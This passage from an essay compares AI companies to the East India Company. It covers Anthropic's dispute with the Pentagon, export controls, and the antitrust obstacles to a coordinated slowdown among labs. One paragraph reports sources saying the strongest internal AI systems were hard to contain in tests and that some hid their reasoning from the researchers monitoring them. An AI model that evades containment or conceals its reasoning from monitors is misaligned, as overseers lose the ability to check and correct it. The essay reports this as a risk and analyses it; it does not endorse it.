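Parliament did much less for the Indian rulers. The 1784 act declared that schemes of conquest in India were against the nation's wishes, yet Wellesley made his treaties with Hyderabad and Awadh more than a decade later. A letter to London and its answer could take a year. The directors recalled him in 1805, largely because his wars cost too much, but the Company kept the land. In 1858 the Crown took over the Company's alliances and army, so the princes passed from one ruler to another. Something similar could happen to a country that came to depend on an American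 AI company if the US government later took control of the company.

### What favours the AI companies

Amodei thinks that neither governments nor companies can safely be fully entrusted with AI. In his June 2026 essay, he cites the East India Company and American big business of the late nineteenth century as examples of companies that captured the state or became partly like states themselves. To restrain companies, he proposes compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous systems. He also wants AI companies to divide power internally more than other firms do, and gives the example of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

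The warning deserves some weight because Amodei is asking for limits on his own business, though his company, Anthropic, also drafted the testing rules it wants Congress to adopt. The trust is a weaker check than Parliament was because Anthropic designed it for itself.

Companies can also keep their best systems to themselves. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, including one over whether to stop releasing the most advanced systems and use them only internally. Outsiders might then get access only through particular products, such as those for business, science or mathematics. Customers would be much like the Nizam, who benefited from the Company's troops but did not command them.

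A company may be unable to control its own powerful AI system. Mills' sources said that the strongest systems were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning from the researchers monitoring them. The East India Company faced a similar danger with its soldiers. Most of its Bengal army mutinied in 1857, and the company lost India the next year. An AI company that tried to dominate others with systems it could not trust would put itself and everyone else at enormous risk.

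Governments have also come to rely on the companies. The American Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's AI system, Claude, in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that President Trump told every federal agency in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but also announced a six-month phase-out. The government was openly hostile to Anthropic, yet it apparently needed half a year to replace the company.

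### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

That order came out of a dispute over who decides how the armed forces may use AI. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion, Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

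The government acted against Anthropic under two laws, and the courts disagreed about the results. The broader measures included barring defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record of its reasons "slim", and the court set aside that designation on 27 August. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk.

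Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, the technology industry's trade association, warned that more kinds of conduct now count as a supply-chain risk (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

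The best argument for the Pentagon is that an army cannot safely depend on a supplier that may object during a war. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of "mission-critical" AI keeping control over lawful military uses. The East India Company's allies had that problem. The Nizam, for example, could not send the Company's troops wherever he liked.

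However, Anthropic asked to limit only two uses, both of which would have increased the state's power over people. A company that can refuse such uses can check the power of the strongest state, though voters did not choose it and cannot remove it. If companies must accept every lawful use, they are less likely to become rulers, but the American government gains fuller control of the systems that other countries fear, which may be the greater danger for an ally.

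So far the contest favours the state. Its export-control order in June took Anthropic's newest systems off the market, and Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, notes that the government then restricted OpenAI's best systems too. The government used only its powers over exports and purchasing. Anthropic obeyed the export order and took the Pentagon dispute to court. The Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic, but it did not get the contract it wanted, because the company did not drop its conditions.

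### Limits that companies enforce on one another

Companies might also form their own league and restrain one another without waiting for governments. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

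A prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. Suppose two AI companies each earn 10 if both slow down and 6 if both race. If only one races, it earns 14 and the other earns 2. Each company therefore earns 4 more by racing, whatever its rival does. To make slowing down worthwhile, the expected penalty for racing must exceed 4. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the penalty must be more than 8, and if they catch 80 per cent, it must be more than 5.

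*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that the evaluators could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whatever the others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to how fast AI advances, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei wanted to slow progress without halting the training of new systems. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly expressed support the same day.

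Six days later, on 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued all four companies. They claim that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors that would give customers worse products for their money. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law.

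Public statements of support fall far short of a binding agreement, so this claim may be hard to prove. A league that could enforce limits would be much easier to challenge in court. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that American courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harm to competition. But they condemn some agreements automatically, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example.

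Felstead applies this to a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the plan, a company whose AI system fails a safety test stops developing it and notifies the other companies, which pause work on similar systems until somebody has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit to the plan.

| Form of the pause | What connects the companies | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
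| Each company decides for itself | Public pressure | Low |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor | A failed test at one company can stop work at the others | Easier to defend, but uncertain |
| All the companies sign one agreement | A shared duty to stop, usually with checks and penalties | High, because a court might condemn it automatically |

The law therefore discourages the inspections and penalties that would solve the prisoner's dilemma. Felstead adds that a court might refuse even to consider safety as a justification. An engineers' association once argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Companies that lost could owe three times the damage they had caused, and individual states could sue them even if the federal government was lenient.

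Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that companies could begin work without waiting for an exemption or new legislation. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports both positions. It also reports that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". Felstead favours a narrow exception with conditions that keep companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

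A pact led by the company in front deserves suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei sees an advantage in coordinated pacing because developers would keep their commercial positions, but this could turn a temporary disadvantage for smaller companies into a lasting one. The proposed evaluators would help, because the leader would not be judging its rivals, but only if the leader did not choose and pay the evaluators.

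A waiver for conversations would also do little to punish cheating. Without a contract, companies cannot fine one another and can only withhold supplies. Google, for example, provides Anthropic with computing power, so it could enforce a pact against Anthropic much more easily than Anthropic could against Google. A law requiring every developer to stop at a stated danger level would work better. Felstead notes that obeying such a law would not be a conspiracy. Courts would penalize violators, so no company would gain power over the others by enforcing the rules. But the enforcer would then be a state, and its law would not bind developers abroad.

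### How to tell rule from market share

A company would start to rule when a government changed its laws or foreign policy on matters unrelated to the company's product because the government could not risk losing the company's service. A company can have enormous revenue, and even a monopoly, without that power. Successful lobbying would be weaker evidence of rule, since officials can refuse a lobbyist without losing a service their hospitals need.

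The terms of government contracts would give an earlier warning. The East India Company made its allies dismiss their French officers and, in Awadh, most of their own troops. An AI company would be doing something similar if it defended a country's networks on condition that the country used no other supplier, or if the country dismissed the staff who could have taken over the work. Debts to the company would be more serious if it accepted tax revenue, land or police powers instead of money, as the East India Company accepted Berar. No AI company is known to have made such a bargain.

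Researchers could measure dependence by estimating how long a government could run essential services without the company, and how long the company could survive without that government's permission to operate. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, whereas the June export order took effect within hours. If removing the company's systems came to take several years, and the company could move its data centres beyond the government's reach, the balance of power would have shifted toward the company.

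The clearest evidence would be a company that ignored a court order and that the government could not then shut down. The East India Company never escaped government control in this way, and it depended on officers who were unlikely to fight Parliament. Amodei similarly warns that a government's automated weapons might obey unlawful orders that trained people would refuse. A company that ran such weapons would have less reason to fear that its staff would disobey.

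However, a company can rule another country without defying its own government. The East India Company answered to Parliament when it took half of Awadh. An AI company that obeyed every order from the US government could still gain that kind of control over a small country that had entrusted it with defending its networks, and American officials might see no reason to object.
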